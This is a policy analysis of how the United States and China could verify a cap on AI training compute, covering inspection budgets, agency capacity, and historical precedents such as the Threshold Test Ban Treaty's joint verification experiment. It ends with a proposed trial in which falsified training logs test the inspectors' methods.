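Switching chips off would be the most reliable check for the training-cap example, since a chip without power can't train anything. It would also be extremely expensive, because the 100,000-chip site would have $3 billion of hardware sitting idle, at $30,000 a chip, and hospitals, banks and government offices may depend on the models it runs. A government might accept a week-long shutdown of a few suspicious servers, but would be unlikely to ratify a treaty that could close its largest data centres whenever a sensor reading was unclear.

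## Judging whether agencies have the capacity to do the checking

The verification methods that governments could use today depend mostly on people and physical access, so they can fail because an agency has too few people or has assigned them to other work. In 1995 American satellites photographed India preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran, and US diplomats persuaded India to call it off. The satellites were still photographing the site in May 1998, but Washington missed the preparations for the five tests India carried out that month. India had learned to hide the work better. A review led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, also found that US intelligence agencies were collecting more images than their analysts could examine. An assessor who looked only at the quality of the satellites would have overestimated America's ability to detect an Indian test.

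The Iran review act required the secretary of state to judge whether the inspectors had enough money, staff and authority. The assessor of an AI agreement should ask the same about every agency that would check it, including the intelligence agencies.

### A capacity audit

The audit covers eight kinds of capacity.

| Capacity | What the assessor should ask | What the training-cap example needs |
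|---|---|---|
| Collection | How often can the agency get the evidence, and what would it stop watching to do so? | Frequent images of likely sites, plus trade records and intercepts |
| Processing | How much of the material does anyone examine, and how soon? | Results well within the 230 days allowed for finding hidden chips |
| Analysis | How many analysts work on this subject full time? | People who can combine chip counts, power records and informants' reports |
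| Technical expertise | Could the staff recognise a false training log? | Engineers who have trained models on thousands of chips |
| Legal access | Which law or treaty lets the agency enter, copy records and question staff? | Entry to declared facilities in the other country |
| Secure facilities | Where can the agency keep and study other people's secrets? | Cleared offices, and a neutral data centre for re-running work |
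| Money | Has the legislature provided the money or only discussed it? | Funding for several years |
| Time to build | When will each missing piece work? | A date before the cap begins |

The assessor should give credit only for capacity that exists or has funding, and list promised improvements separately with their dates. Otherwise a favourable report may depend on a laboratory that Congress later declines to pay for.

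A shortage of one capacity can waste the others. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a satellite photographs a hidden site in time, a 50 per cent chance that somebody examines the picture before the deadline, and a 70 per cent chance that this person recognises the site. The overall chance of detection is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 32 per cent. Perfect satellite coverage would raise it only to 35 per cent, while examining every picture on time would raise it to 63 per cent.

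Examining every picture takes a lot of people. If China has 30,000 buildings that could each house 5,000 chips, and an analyst spends 15 minutes a month on each building, the work takes 90,000 hours a year, or 60 analysts working 1,500 hours each. Software could do most of the sorting, but the image classifier described earlier missed every small data centre in its test.

An agency can have all eight capacities and still not do the checking because it has higher priorities. The Antarctic Treaty has let the United States inspect other countries' stations since 1961. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the Senate about a recent American inspection of China's Zhongshan station, the first there since 2012. The United States already had the right to inspect the station during those years. The assessor should therefore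 ask each agency where the AI agreement would rank among its priorities and which existing task would lose staff.

### An inspection budget

Suppose that China declares 50 large data centres in the training-cap example, and that the treaty allows the United States to send four inspectors to each one six times a year, for five days at a time. The work comes to

50 sites × 6 visits × 4 inspectors × 5 days = 6,000 person-days a year.

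If an inspector can spend 150 days a year in the field, the United States needs 40 inspectors. China needs a similar number for American sites.

An estimate of 150 days is optimistic. In recent years, the IAEA's roughly 275 inspectors have spent about 14,000 days a year in the field, including travel. That is about 50 days each, because inspectors also have to prepare visits, write reports and train. At that rate, 6,000 person-days would require nearly 120 inspectors.

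Six visits also leave each site without inspectors for 335 days a year. If the visits begin at random times, the chance that at least one begins during a secret training run lasting T days is

1 − (1 − T/365)^6.

The chance that inspectors arrive during the run is almost 100 per cent for the 289-day run on 100,000 chips, 84 per cent for a 96-day run on 300,000 chips, and 39 per cent for a 29-day run on a million. These figures are upper limits on the chance that visits alone would detect the run, because inspectors who arrive in time still have to notice it. The largest sites therefore need either recording equipment that both sides trust or people who stay on site.

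Continuous presence costs far more. In the table below, round-the-clock presence means two inspectors on each of three daily shifts.

| Arrangement | Person-days a year | Inspectors at 150 field days each |
|---|---|---|
| Six visits a year to all 50 sites | 6,000 | 40 |
| Two inspectors at every site each day, on one shift | 36,500 | 244 |
| Round-the-clock presence at the 10 largest sites, visits to the other 40 | 26,700 | 178 |
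| Round-the-clock presence at all 50 sites | 109,500 | 730 |

Inspectors who live near a site travel less. If each could work there 220 days a year, keeping six people on rotation around the clock at each of 50 data centres would take about 500 inspectors. But a resident team may be larger than six. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors outside a single Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and they stayed for 13 years. Teams of 30 at all 50 data centres would total 1,500 people.

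Inspectors also need analysts, technicians, interpreters and managers. The IAEA's safeguards department, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has had roughly 900 staff and contractors, including 275 inspectors. At the same ratio, 40 inspectors would need an organisation of about 130 people. At an assumed $300,000 a person, including travel and equipment, this would cost $39 million a year. Round-the-clock presence at all 50 sites would take about 2,400 people and $720 million a year, roughly a quarter of the price of the chips in one 100,000-chip data centre. Neither government could plausibly claim it can't afford the checks, though budget officials may still refuse to fund them.

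Each government must also escort the foreign inspectors it admits. One escort for each visiting inspector would add another 6,000 person-days, and companies will want their own staff present too.

A determined government can assemble inspectors quickly. The Reagan administration created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, and its teams began work in the Soviet Union that July. Within two months they had visited more than 100 sites. But the agency could borrow officers and Russian speakers from the armed forces, and its task of counting and measuring missiles was much easier than checking a training log. An AI inspectorate would need engineers who understand large clusters of chips, some of whom would have to speak Mandarin. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the committee reported it in May, would close the intelligence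 agencies' Foreign Languages Program. The agencies can train linguists in other ways, but an assessor should ask which ones they would use.

### What American intelligence knows about Chinese AI

The best public test of American knowledge of Chinese AI came when the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models in December 2024 and January 2025. The models came close to the leading American ones at a much lower reported cost, and DeepSeek's progress caught officials and researchers off guard. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said that her company had earlier told senior officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025).

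An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, notes that Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek and its ambitions since 2023 and that private analysts had written about its abilities. It also cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Most intelligence work is secret, so outsiders can't rule out that some analysts understood DeepSeek's progress well, but senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The agencies may therefore have lacked people who could recognise what the public evidence meant and get a warning to the right official.

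This failure is weaker evidence about the agencies' ability to find a run above 10^27 FLOP. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of the first model. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the training-cap example, that is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1/250 of the cap. An illegal run would be far larger and easier to detect. But DeepSeek's success shows that the agencies also have to watch for more efficient training methods.

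Outside estimates of Chinese chip production still vary widely. The Institute for Progress puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to the Hudson Institute. The gap between those figures is 98,000 chips, more than three times the 30,000 in the hidden cluster from the training-cap example, and a B300 is considerably faster than the chips in that cluster. Intelligence agencies may have a narrower range, and the assessor should ask to see it and the reasons for it.

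The Cipher Brief's article argues that intelligence agencies still devote most of their collection and analysis to traditional security threats. It adds that intelligence officers must clear onerous bureaucratic hurdles before contacting experts in American industry, because their agencies treat the contact as a form of intelligence collection. That rule protects Americans from domestic spying, but it makes it harder for the agencies to get technical expertise from the people who have most of it. The assessor could reasonably ask for a standing arrangement under which named engineers advise the agencies.

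AI has since become more prominent in intelligence work. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls it a major subtheme of the agencies' annual threat assessment, which covers AI's use in combat and its economic importance. But verification would compete with other work on China. Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation says in The War Zone's *Can U.S. Intel Keep Up With China's Tsunami Of Weapons Developments?* that China's large and growing stock of modern weapons challenges American intelligence collection. Protecting American AI labs would also need many of the same specialists. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

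### What Congress has asked the agencies to find out

Members of Congress have proposed useful studies of Chinese AI, but Congress has enacted only narrower measures. AIP's *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025* (2025) describes a House bill that would order a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI systems. AIP records no action on the bill since its introduction in December 2025.

The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act*, introduced in 2026 by Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, is closer to what an assessor needs. It would require the secretaries of commerce and state to report within 180 days, and then every year for three years, on leading Chinese models and the hardware behind them. The reports would cover:

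- the training compute of each model, including the precision of the numbers used
- the number, type and location of the chips in each cluster
- the chips that Chinese companies produced in the past year
- the quantity of American chips diverted to China
- Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad

These are almost all the figures needed to calculate a chip balance. Congress should also require the secretaries to state each figure's margin of error.

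By contrast, the intelligence provision that Congress did enact in December 2025 concerns the agencies' own use of AI. It creates chief AI officers and encourages agencies to share their systems, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025). Most of the AI provisions in the Senate committee's bill for 2027 also concern the agencies' own systems, such as those on labelling AI output used in targeting and banning certain models. One calls for proliferation assessments of AI technology exports, but no section title mentions checking an agreement. The bill puts the amounts for particular intelligence activities in a classified schedule, so only an assessor with clearance could find out how much money goes to monitoring Chinese AI.

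Top American officials doubted in September 2026 whether anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). A capacity audit could separate doubts about what the methods can do from doubts about agencies that have no staff for the job, and more money would resolve only the doubts about staffing.

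### The American and British AI institutes

Both governments have technical bodies that test advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute is the larger, with a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff as of 2025. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor in the 2024 financial year.

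Congress gave NIST $10 million for evaluating Chinese models in 2026, The Star reported. At $300,000 a person and $2 an hour to rent a chip, that could pay for 20 staff and about 230 chips for a year, which is reasonable for testing models that Chinese companies publish. The American centre compared DeepSeek's downloadable models with American ones in September 2025 and found that DeepSeek's lagged behind. But a downloaded model does not come with a trustworthy record of how much compute its developer used, and a secret model would not be available to download.

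The institutes' access to unreleased models is also a weak basis for verification. American and British companies let them test some models before release under voluntary agreements. Neither institute has a legal right to enter a data centre, and Chinese companies have no duty to give them unreleased models. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* relays the website India Narrative's argument that the US government will depend on assurances from AI companies until it can assess advanced systems independently. A training cap would require it to assess foreign systems as well.

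Getting China to hand over the records and models is a bigger obstacle than paying for computing. In the sampling example for declared data centres, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could re-run 280 records in 12 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost less than $600,000, well within NIST's $10 million. The House bill that would authorise $100 million for the American centre's work on testing and verification standards could help build such a cluster, if Congress passes it.

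### The State Department's verification staff

The State Department has had officials who specialise in verification for decades, though it has repeatedly moved them. Before a reorganisation in 2010, the verification bureau had about 100 employees and the nonproliferation bureau about 225, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*. The verification bureau's successor had a budget of $31 million in 2013 and 141 employees in 2014. In 2023 the department renamed it the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, dropping the word "verification".

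In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged this bureau with the nonproliferation bureau. DiNanno, the under secretary in charge, testified that the merger was long overdue and that the old bureaus had often been at odds but now worked together. He also oversees a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which deals with malicious uses of AI and carried out the inspection in Antarctica. The verification specialists and the officials responsible for AI threats are therefore in different bureaus, and the department would have to decide which would lead on an AI agreement.

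Before the State Department merged its arms control and nonproliferation offices, current and former officials expected the merger to reduce the government's capacity. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reported their concern that fewer senior officials would have less time for these subjects, and that cuts and retirements could remove specialised knowledge. He also recalls that Senator Richard Lugar objected in 2010 to putting arms control and verification in one bureau. Combining them risks having officials assess their own agreements.

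In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, Schwartz and Wier (2025), both former officials in the nonproliferation bureau, disagree that the merger itself would do harm. They argue that the dividing lines between the two bureaus were hard to explain, that Russia and China's lack of interest is the real barrier to arms control, and that funding and staffing matter much more than the organisation chart. They also point out that special envoys have often led important negotiations and sometimes ignored the department's own experts.

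They are probably right that staffing matters more, but on 11 July 2025, the day the old verification bureau closed, the department began firing more than 1,300 employees (Lee, 2025). Most were civil servants, who tend to stay with one subject longer than diplomats do. The total covers the whole department, so it doesn't show how many verification specialists left. DiNanno's combined budget of $9.1 billion doesn't show this either, because nearly all of it is foreign assistance. The assessor needs to know how many people in the merged bureau have verified a treaty, and how many of them could follow an argument about chips.

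The same people have other work, including export controls, visa checks, nuclear cooperation agreements and chemical weapons, according to DiNanno's list of the merged bureau's tasks. He also wants to use AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons in "the very near term". That project might teach officials something about AI, but it would take time they could otherwise spend preparing to inspect data centres.

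### What the IAEA has that an AI inspectorate would need

The IAEA is the obvious comparison because it already inspects civilian technology that states could misuse. It has had a regular budget for verification of roughly €150 million a year, plus voluntary contributions, to check more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in over 180 countries. Member states have held its regular budget close to zero real growth for most years since the mid-1980s, although the amount of nuclear material it has to check has kept rising. A new AI inspectorate's workload could also outgrow its budget as countries build more data centres.

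The IAEA's costs are only a rough guide for AI, because many of its methods rely on measuring nuclear material. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find traces of enriched uranium that was there years earlier, but a training run leaves no such residue. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) therefore assesses each of the agency's 24 verification tools on how complex an AI version would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start. She discusses three of the tools in detail.

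She rates a public database most highly. The IAEA has one called the Open Source Information System, which automatically gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements, photographs and other public material twice a day. Software tags each item by country, facility and likely relevance. Analysts confirm or discard the items for the countries they cover, which takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. An AI version could collect information on chip shipments, model releases, patents and research papers. Researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and it might have brought the early articles about DeepSeek to the right analyst. It would be little help with a project that produced no public information.

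Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA about uranium exports or small transactions they have no duty to declare. AI developers could likewise publish more about their compute use and the results of attempts to misuse their models. She is hopeful partly because companies want to avoid stricter laws, but they might report selectively for the same reason.

Hardware inventories get a low rating. Nuclear facilities give the IAEA an itemised list of their material, and data-centre operators could do the same for chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec considers this sound in principle but unlikely to happen soon, because it would need a central body with the power to demand the lists. That objection is weaker for the training-cap example. The United States and Russia exchanged lists of missiles under New START without a central body, and Washington and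 Beijing could do the same with chips. They would need a treaty and enough staff to check the lists.

Krawec is most useful on how the IAEA combines evidence. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with information from sources such as public records and other governments, and it reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Anyone assessing a country's capacity to verify an AI agreement should check that somebody has the job of making this comparison. If satellite analysts, chip-trade specialists and inspectors work for separate agencies and never see one another's results, the country may have all the evidence it needs and still miss a violation.

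### Evidence that governments cannot share

Secret evidence may persuade only the government that holds it. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the 1987 missile treaty, but did not name the missile until late 2017 or explain much of its evidence until late 2018. Its NATO allies formally endorsed the accusation in December 2018. A four-year delay would be far too long under a cap on AI training, because a violator with 100,000 chips could finish a prohibited training run in 289 days.

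Agencies have good reasons for keeping evidence secret. In 1995, American diplomats confronted Indian officials with a satellite photograph of preparations for a nuclear test. This helped to stop the test, but India also learned what the satellites could detect and used that knowledge to hide its preparations three years later. An intercepted message can be even harder to share, because it may reveal the one person or cable it could have come from.

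But evidence can also lose its value while a government withholds it. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007, and the United States did not brief the IAEA until the following April. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the site and put up another building.

An agency can avoid some of these problems by using its secret information to choose where inspectors go. Suppose an informant tells the United States that a warehouse near Chengdu holds 5,000 undeclared chips. The United States would request a visit to the warehouse without giving its reason. If inspectors found the chips, the United States could publish the photographs and serial numbers without mentioning the informant. If China refused entry, other governments would at least know about the refusal. In 1993 the IAEA showed its governing board American satellite images of a suspected nuclear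 waste site in North Korea. The board backed a demand for access, and North Korea's refusal itself became evidence.

For verification to work, the treaty must give inspectors a right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. It must also allow some visits when inspectors don't suspect a violation, so that the host can't assume that a spy's information prompted every request. China would worry that the United States was using these visits to look at military sites, so a yearly limit on them would be a reasonable concession.

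Public estimates can also help, because officials can show them to Beijing, allies and voters. The Husted–Warner bill would require an unclassified report with an optional classified annex, and would make the secretaries publish figures on Chinese chip production as far as they can without exposing sources and methods. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, however, includes new requirements for sharing intelligence with countries "of significant concern", which could complicate showing Beijing the evidence behind an accusation. Before the agreement takes effect, the assessor should ask the agencies to work through a hypothetical violation and decide what they would be willing to show, to whom and how soon.

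### An international body or national agencies

The main argument for a new international technical body is that other countries would be more likely to believe its findings than those of a national agency. The American and Chinese governments would each dismiss a finding by the other that a company in their own country had broken the cap. A permanent body could also keep its specialists when a national government loses interest or reorganises a ministry. If more countries joined, one inspectorate would be cheaper than having every country inspect every other, and countries without spy satellites could rely on its work.

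But such a body would take years to build. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and the first inspections under it took place in June 1997. Governments used some of that time to recruit and train inspectors, which is a good model, but four years is a long time in AI. The body would also depend on its members for money. Kimball reported that the Trump administration's 2026 budget request proposed pausing most American contributions to international organisations. States can also interfere with the staff. In 2023 Iran withdrew permission for several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors to work there.

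Secrecy is an even greater difficulty. An international staff would lack the superpowers' best intelligence, and AI companies would fear that inspectors from rival countries would steal their models. Spies can also ruin an inspection agency's reputation for neutrality. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American agents had worked under cover on the UN team searching Iraq for banned weapons, which seemed to confirm what Iraq had long alleged.

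National agencies already have satellites, informants and cleared staff. They can act without waiting for an international board to agree, and American and Russian inspectors checked compliance with New START directly for years. One objection is that their findings persuade few people abroad. Another is that each government can quietly underfund its own agency or discourage it from reporting an awkward violation. National inspectors also have a motive to look for commercial and military secrets while inside a data centre. Many countries could never afford such agencies.

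Krawec suggests starting with an international research initiative, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, before creating a treaty body. The initiative could develop standards for measuring compute and auditing models, which inspectors of any nationality would need. But China is not an OECD member, so working with it there would be awkward. Krawec also raises the possibility of a new organisation to promote cooperation between the two countries, which seems better suited to this agreement.

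In the training-cap example, the United States and China should use their own inspectors and create a small joint body to run the neutral data centre, test the equipment and keep the shared records. The joint body would need no secret intelligence, so the strongest objection to an international inspectorate would hardly apply to it. If a record were disputed, the joint body's findings would be more credible than either government's claims.

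Both governments would have to begin hiring before they sign. A top-secret clearance in the United States can take most of a year, and the model clause requires the assessor to report within twelve months of signing. An agency that waited until then to recruit its engineers might not have them in place until the report was due.

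## Testing the methods before entry into force

An agency with enough inspectors, analysts and money may still not know how well its methods would work in another country's data centre. Before they have any right to inspect, governments can get some evidence on this by rehearsing inspections at home, exchanging sample data, running a joint experiment at a real site, or applying part of an agreement early.

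Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, many governments held practice inspections at their own chemical plants. In September 1989, more than three years before the convention opened for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and visit some of each other's sites. In the training-cap example, Washington and Beijing could each fill in the treaty's declaration form for one real data centre and swap the results. Negotiators would then learn, while they could still change the form, whether both governments count chips and log jobs in the same way, though not whether either declaration was true.

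### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The most instructive joint experiment concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974 but which did not enter into force until 11 December 1990. The treaty limited underground nuclear weapon tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the two sides produced a complete text in five weeks in Moscow, with scientists from both sides arguing their case at a blackboard. The delegations knew that nobody could measure yields exactly, so the protocol required each side to give the other the geology of its test sites and the true yields of some past explosions. They also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations.

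The two sides were to exchange these data only when they exchanged instruments of ratification. Senators hesitated to approve the treaty because they doubted American estimates of Soviet yields, but the United States would not get the data to improve those estimates until they approved it. Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, set the treaty aside to seek a ban on all tests. He failed to get one, partly because of strong opposition within his own administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Both countries meanwhile promised to respect the 150-kiloton limit, and did so for 14 years without the verification system their negotiators had thought essential.

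### Estimating the size of an explosion

Seismometers all over the world can detect an explosion of 150 kilotons. It is much harder to tell 150 kilotons from 200. Seismologists measure the magnitude of the waves, M, and convert it to a yield of q kilotons with the formula

M = a + b log q + c.

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield, and c corrects for the rock beneath the test site. The United States had based its formula largely on its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits waves better, so an identical explosion there produces a larger magnitude. American seismologists had already met this problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

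According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the size of the correction became political. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests' size. The government kept its values of a and b secret. But if b is 0.75 and the true correction is 0.4, using half the correction makes a 150-kiloton explosion look like one of about 280 kilotons. For most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

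Measurements also have random errors. Officials described the American method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. This was misleading because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. With the same range of error, a 200-kiloton test would measure 150 or less about 21 per cent of the time. If the Soviet Union had carried out five such tests, the chance of all five measuring within the 150-kiloton limit would have been about one in 2,500.

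By the late 1980s, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. About the same number of American tests did when seismologists measured them the same way, as one would expect if both countries often tested close to the limit.

Better seismology could have reduced both kinds of error. Combining measurements from three independent types of seismic wave would have cut the random error from a factor of two to a factor of about 1.5, and measuring a few Soviet explosions of known yield would have resolved most of the disagreement about how the rock affected the measurements.

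### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and technicians estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. Based on four experiments in Nevada, the administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons. Pound and Kent (1990), in *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithim*, later found an uncertainty of roughly 26 per cent for yields above 40 kilotons, using data from forty explosions. The method depends on knowing exactly where the cable is, because an error of one metre can change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons, according to van der Vink and Paine.

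CORRTEX also brings foreigners very close to a secret device. The Soviet Union objected at first that the United States might use this access for spying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Private scientists had meanwhile shown that cooperation was possible. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* credits this project with prompting the official experiments.

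The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in May 1988 that each would explode a bomb at its own test site while the other measured the explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that 45 Soviet personnel were in Nevada before the explosion there on 17 August. The Americans measured the Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each team brought its own equipment to both sites, and the Soviet scientists had a cable method similar to CORRTEX.

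In Nevada the two CORRTEX cables gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140, as planned. The American readings were 11 and 16 per cent higher, well within CORRTEX's stated error. They were also above the treaty limit, so the method the United States preferred showed an apparent American violation. The State Department said, reasonably, that the test conformed to the limit. The US government refused to publish the yield of the Soviet test, so outsiders could not compare the methods for that test.

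Negotiators then completed a new protocol that required each side to announce every test in advance. The other side could use CORRTEX on any test above 50 kilotons, inspect the site for tests above 35 kilotons, and record specified tests at three seismic stations in the host country. In *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky judged that the protocol met the standard of effective verification, but at a significant fraction of the cost of the tests themselves. He also warned that it restricted how each country could test. The Senate consented to ratification by 98 votes to 0 in September 1990.

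### What the trial achieved

Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from an archive on cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories, credits the experiment with allowing the two sides to compare their methods and agree on a protocol, which led to ratification. Some participants valued the personal contact more. Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to meet American nuclear physicists.

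Van der Vink and Paine consider the dispute largely a pretext. They argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing weapons, and that years spent on a 150-kiloton limit diverted attention from a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it can't detect secret tests. It works only if the host announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some in the government regarded these limitations as "virtues". The administration also complained that seismologists lacked data from inside the Soviet Union, while rejecting a proposal from members of Congress to install 12 American stations there. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

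Van der Vink and Paine had a stake in the argument. Van der Vink worked for a consortium that installed seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine, the test-ban supporter who disagreed with Kathleen Bailey in 1999, worked for the NRDC. Sceptics also reasonably questioned calibration, because the 1974 protocol gave them no way to check the yields Moscow supplied. American scientists could not measure a Soviet explosion themselves until 1988.

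Even so, the timetable supports the charge of delay. In November 1987 an American negotiator said that the treaties could go to the Senate within six months if the Soviet Union accepted CORRTEX (Los Angeles Times, 1987), but the Senate did not vote until almost three years later. The experiment was probably necessary for ratification, because it gave a sceptical administration results from the method it preferred, but a settlement was scientifically possible much earlier. Testing was nearly over by the time the new system was ready. Ifft records that Soviet teams used their new rights at two American tests and that the Americans never got to use theirs.

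The governments could have avoided much of this by exchanging calibration data when they signed the treaty and agreeing in advance how accurate a method had to be. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered accuracy to within a factor of two good enough. Their successors never had to commit to a figure, so opponents of the treaty could always ask for greater accuracy.

### Seismologists and biologists

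The Group of Scientific Experts, which governments at the Geneva disarmament talks created in 1976, tested monitoring on a much larger scale. It designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data and tested it three times. In 1984, stations in more than 30 countries exchanged basic measurements of the earthquakes and explosions they had detected. In 1991, they exchanged full recordings too. In January 1995, the group began operating a prototype network with a single international data centre near Washington. The group had held forty sessions by March 1995, according to Conference on Disarmament documents. When governments finished the comprehensive test-ban treaty in 1996, they could specify a monitoring network based on one that was already running.

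The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no verification system. In 1991 its members asked VEREX, a committee of government experts, to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". In four sessions in 1992 and 1993, the experts considered 21 measures, from satellite images and surveys of scientific publications to sampling and continuous monitoring inside laboratories. They listed what information each would provide, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost and how far it would expose commercial secrets. They concluded that some of the measures would help strengthen the convention.

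Governments then spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a binding protocol. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, saying that it would not improve compliance and would harm American security and business. The negotiations collapsed. VEREX had worked mainly by discussion. A few governments held trial inspections of their own, but VEREX had no joint field results on how often inspectors would catch a hidden weapons programme or what secrets they would learn. Such results might not have changed the administration's mind, but they would have made its claims easier to test.

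Biological weapons production is also harder to detect than nuclear testing. A nuclear explosion produces a distinctive signal that crosses continents, but the same fermenter can make a vaccine one month and a weapon the next. AI training is more like the biological case, because the same chips can do permitted work before and after a prohibited training run. AI negotiators therefore need field trials more than the seismologists did, and should expect less clear results.

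### AI pilots so far

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* cites the 1988 experiment as a precedent for cooperation on AI. Engineers have begun to build tools that a joint trial could use, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system records network traffic and re-runs some of the work to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

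Lucid's arrangement is closer to what a treaty assessor needs, because the attackers decide what to try. However, both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither project is a trial between rival governments. Other designs are less advanced. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that operators could add to existing chips without letting confidential data leave the building, but it asks readers to look for weaknesses in the written design before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. Shih and colleagues also call for more research and testing.

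### A trial for the training cap

In 1988 both governments wanted the measurements to succeed, and neither tried to disguise its explosion. A trial of AI verification methods has to include attempts at deception, because false logs are one of the main things inspectors would look for. The design below is the author's own.

The United States and China would each set aside 1,280 chips in one working data centre, divided into ten groups of 128. For 12 weeks the chips would do a known mixture of training, inference and other work. Each group's weekly log would be one case, giving 240 across the two sites. Half the logs would be true, and the other half would each contain one of four falsehoods.

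| Planted falsehood | Cases | Main method on trial |
|---|---|---|
| Training logged as inference | 30 | Power sensors and re-running |
| A job logged as using twice the chips it needed | 30 | Judging the efficiency of re-run work |
| Undeclared work between logged jobs | 30 | Power and network records |
| A further-trained model logged as the tested one | 30 | Hashes and comparison of answers |

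A small joint team would write the script and give both governments a hash of it before the trial, so that nobody could change the answers later. The inspectors would not know how many logs were false. American and Chinese specialists would each devise half of the deceptions at both sites, because a host working alone might save its best deceptions for real use. The organisers should pay the specialists a bonus for every falsehood the inspectors miss.

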